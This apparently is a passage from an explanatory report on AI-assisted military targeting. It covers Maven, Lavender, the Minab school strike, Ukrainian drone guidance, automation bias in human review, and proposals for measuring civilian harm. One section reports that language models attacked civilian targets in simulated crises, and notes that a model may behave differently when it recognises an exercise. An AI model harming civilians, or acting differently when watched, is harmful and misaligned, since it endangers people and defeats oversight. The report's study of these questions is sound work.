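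The Intercept's article included no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, since a large improvement should have shown up in them, but they do not show that Maven made any given strike more dangerous.

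### Barisha and al-Qaim

The cause of a strike can be hard to establish even when someone has said that AI was involved. In October 2019, American troops raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

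If Barakat's account is right, the network correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander then treated the people in it as a threat. This attack would count as a success in the network's accuracy score.

An American strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in western Iraq in February 2024. American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that the AI system Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. For *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars asked the command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first said there was no sign of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer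 had described. Al-Rawi's brother said the strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi, which suggests collateral damage more than misidentification.

### Lavender and the 10% error rate

The best-known error rate for a targeting system comes from an April 2024 report in the Israeli magazine *+972*. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, cited six Israeli intelligence officers and described a system called Lavender that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The score drew on signs such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with a known militant. At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

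According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of the marked names by hand about two weeks into the war, found that roughly 90% had a link to Hamas, and then approved wide use of the list. The 10% error rate is the share of marked people whom the checkers did not consider members. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 7% and 14%. Ten percent of all 37,000 names would be 3,700 people.

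The error rate depended on where the army set the cut-off score. Lowering it adds people with weaker links to the list, so a rate measured one week might not hold the next. The rate also depended on what the checkers counted as membership, since an official with a desk job in the Hamas government may be a civilian under the law. It did not cover mistakes made after someone was on the list. For example, a man could give his phone to a relative, and the army might then track and bomb the relative.

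The 10% error rate also excluded bystanders. The officers told Abraham that the army often attacked marked men at home, and that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. If 100 strikes on homes each killed the marked man and three members of his family, ten of the marked men would be misidentified, and 300 family members would also die. A list with no misidentified men would have prevented only a small part of that harm.

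The Israeli military disputes this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The two sides disagree mainly about what people did with the output. One of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added-value as a human", as Airwars also recounts. The army appears not to have published its own accuracy check, which could settle part of the dispute.

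### The Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles. The United States had said by June that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it had not accepted blame or published its findings when the Associated Press (2026) reviewed the case in July.

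The error fairly clearly came from outdated data. The building had once been part of the base, but it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images later showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but the note was in a system not connected to the main database. Just Security describes how officers then reportedly prepared the coordinates without checking current images.

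AI's role is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. They said that the Maven Smart System included the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of American reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

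In an earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) put the blame entirely on people, citing former officers who thought the site came from a target list the military had built up over decades. The officers said AI mostly helped find moving or unknown targets. Albergotti argues that AI might well have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images, and an internet search would have found the school. Both accounts can be true, because analysts could have mislabelled the building years before Maven recommended it based on their label.

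Other sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, this part of the software worked and people overrode it. If the staff who relied on Maven saw no alert, the design was at least partly at fault. The unpublished inquiry could show which of these happened, or whether two separate programs were involved.

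The school had been wrongly labelled in the records for about ten years, and because it was a fixed building, the military could have checked it at any time before the war. The speed of AI-assisted targeting may then have removed the last chance to catch the mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into strikes faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site after cuts to their team.

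Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that the UN mission rejected the claim that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission's findings do not contradict the evidence about old data, because attackers can aim precisely at a building they have mistaken for something else.

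Randomness almost certainly did not cause the error. Maven would have received the same wrong label on every run, so a deterministic version would have had the same problem. A geographic boundary copied from the old plan of the base would also have included the school.

### Automated final guidance in Ukraine

With small attack drones in Ukraine, a pilot usually chooses the target and software handles only the end of the flight. The pilot steers by live video over a radio link. Jamming is often strongest near the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. With automated final guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's software follows it through the last few hundred metres without the link.

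Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of five to ten. This is the clearest gain in accuracy from AI in any of these cases, but the figures come from interviews and operational reports, not a controlled trial. Units with the new drones may also have had better crews or easier targets.

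Most of the gain probably came from defeating the jammers. Following an object that a person has marked is also much easier than finding one. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk says that software that searches for targets by itself catches fewer than half of them because the rest are camouflaged.

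Bondar's figures do not cover what happened to civilians. Better guidance should reduce stray crashes, but the software may switch to another vehicle when two cross in front of the camera, and the pilot cannot call off the attack after losing the link. Accuracy also does not protect civilians from a pilot who means to attack them. UN monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, and the cameras on these drones let operators see whom they are attacking.

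### Language models in simulated wars

No public field record exists for language models that choose targets by themselves, so researchers have turned to simulation. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects in Drinkall's 90 simulated crises. Drinkall assigned each possible strike a simulated number of civilian casualties and averaged that number across the strikes each model chose. The average was 28.4 casualties for Llama 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the models, it rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

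The same model behaved differently from run to run. Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation means that at least a tenth of its runs had none, while others had one or more. Researchers would need to repeat an identical crisis many times to separate chance from the effect of the region.

These figures are poor evidence about fielded systems. The models chose from a fixed list of actions, so the rate of civilian strikes depended partly on how many civilian targets the list included. Another language model described the consequences, and no lawyer reviewed the models' choices. A model may also act differently if it recognises an exercise. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how adapted military systems would behave. The most useful result is that models behaved differently in similar crises, which suggests that buyers should compare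 models before choosing one.

### How often people get it wrong

Judging these systems fairly requires comparing them with soldiers, who also misidentify targets. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers during a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. All three sources had agreed, but his men had been fighting for twenty hours, and the intercepts may have led them to expect the enemy.

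Longer observation does not always protect civilians. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul spent about eight hours following a white Toyota driven by an aid worker, and commanders wrongly concluded that he was preparing a bomb attack. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief.

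Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision, because close combat requires judgements about intention. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), the American research organisation CNA makes a broader case for AI as a check, based on thousands of past incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Somalia and elsewhere. A crew focused on one car could easily miss a child walking out of a gate, so CNA suggests software that keeps watching the area around a target and sends an alert when people arrive.

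Few direct comparisons of AI and human accuracy exist. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. The data date from 2024 or earlier, so current networks may do better. They also combine errors such as overlooking a tank, which usually spares the people near it, with errors such as labelling a bus as a tank, which may kill the passengers.

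Total harm to civilians is the number of strikes an army carries out multiplied by the average harm per strike. In Somalia the number of strikes grew by a factor of 2.4, so the harm per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total the same. Maven can be used to warn about civilians, which lowers the harm per strike, or to find targets faster, which raises the number of strikes.

### Human approval under time pressure

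Armed forces usually answer worries about machine errors by pointing out that a person approves every strike. How much this helps depends on the share of errors the person catches. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong targets and rejects no valid ones leaves five errors among 95 approved targets, or 5.3%. A reviewer who catches only one error in twenty leaves 9.5%, close to the 10% with no review.

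To catch an error, a reviewer needs information the machine did not have or did not use. The officers who described Lavender said they mainly checked that the marked person was a man. That check would catch a woman on the list but not a male civilian, such as a teacher. At Minab, a reviewer who looked only at the agency's database would have found the same wrong label that Maven used, which is another case of correlated errors. A current satellite photograph would have been a much better check.

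Experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine even when its advice is useless. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers play the pilot of an armed drone. The volunteers briefly saw photographs marked as enemies or allies, then had to decide from memory whether to attack one of them. A robot then gave an opinion that was actually random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Deference was tempting because the volunteers could not look at the photographs again. An officer with ten minutes to study the original images might do better, but one with 20 seconds is in much the same position as the volunteers.

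In a 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most were less likely to. Training may therefore help, though the participants were not soldiers and no lives depended on their answers.

The speed of these systems makes careful review harder. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran Maven, said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour and that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If that team had to review 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting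 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Armies often choose to rush the review of targets. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 40 analysts could finish in roughly four weeks. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, and 21 people could have spent ten minutes on each in one eight-hour shift. There is no time for this when a rocket launcher is about to fire, but there is for a building that has been on a list for ten years or a suspect whose identity will be the same next week.

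### Data for a fair comparison

To find out whether AI helps or harms civilians, investigators first need to know which strikes used it. For each proposed target, the army would have to record what the software suggested, what data it used, how long a person spent reviewing the suggestion, and whether they accepted it. Someone outside the chain of command would later establish what the target actually was and who was hurt. Records of rejected suggestions are also needed to calculate how many errors the reviewers caught.

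The United States is publishing less about civilian harm in some places. Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, although it has declared at least 104 strikes in Somalia this year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Congress does require an annual report on civilian harm, and in this year's report the United States accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, 2026, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*). Adding a column for AI use to that report would take very little work if the army kept the records.

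Investigators could then compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules of engagement, in the same region and against similar targets. If 20% of strikes harmed civilians without AI and 14% did with it, a study would need about 600 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would take more than a decade to reach that many in Somalia at this year's pace, but a campaign like the one in Iran could reach it within days.

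Human review is easier to measure because it can be tested without firing a weapon. An army could take 1,000 old target files that it has since checked, including 50 that turned out to be mistakes, such as schools and clinics. It would give some officers one minute per file and others ten, with and without a recommendation from the software, and count how many of the 50 each group approved. It should also run the software alone on the same files and compare its error rate with that of the officers who worked without it, since they are the people the software would replace.
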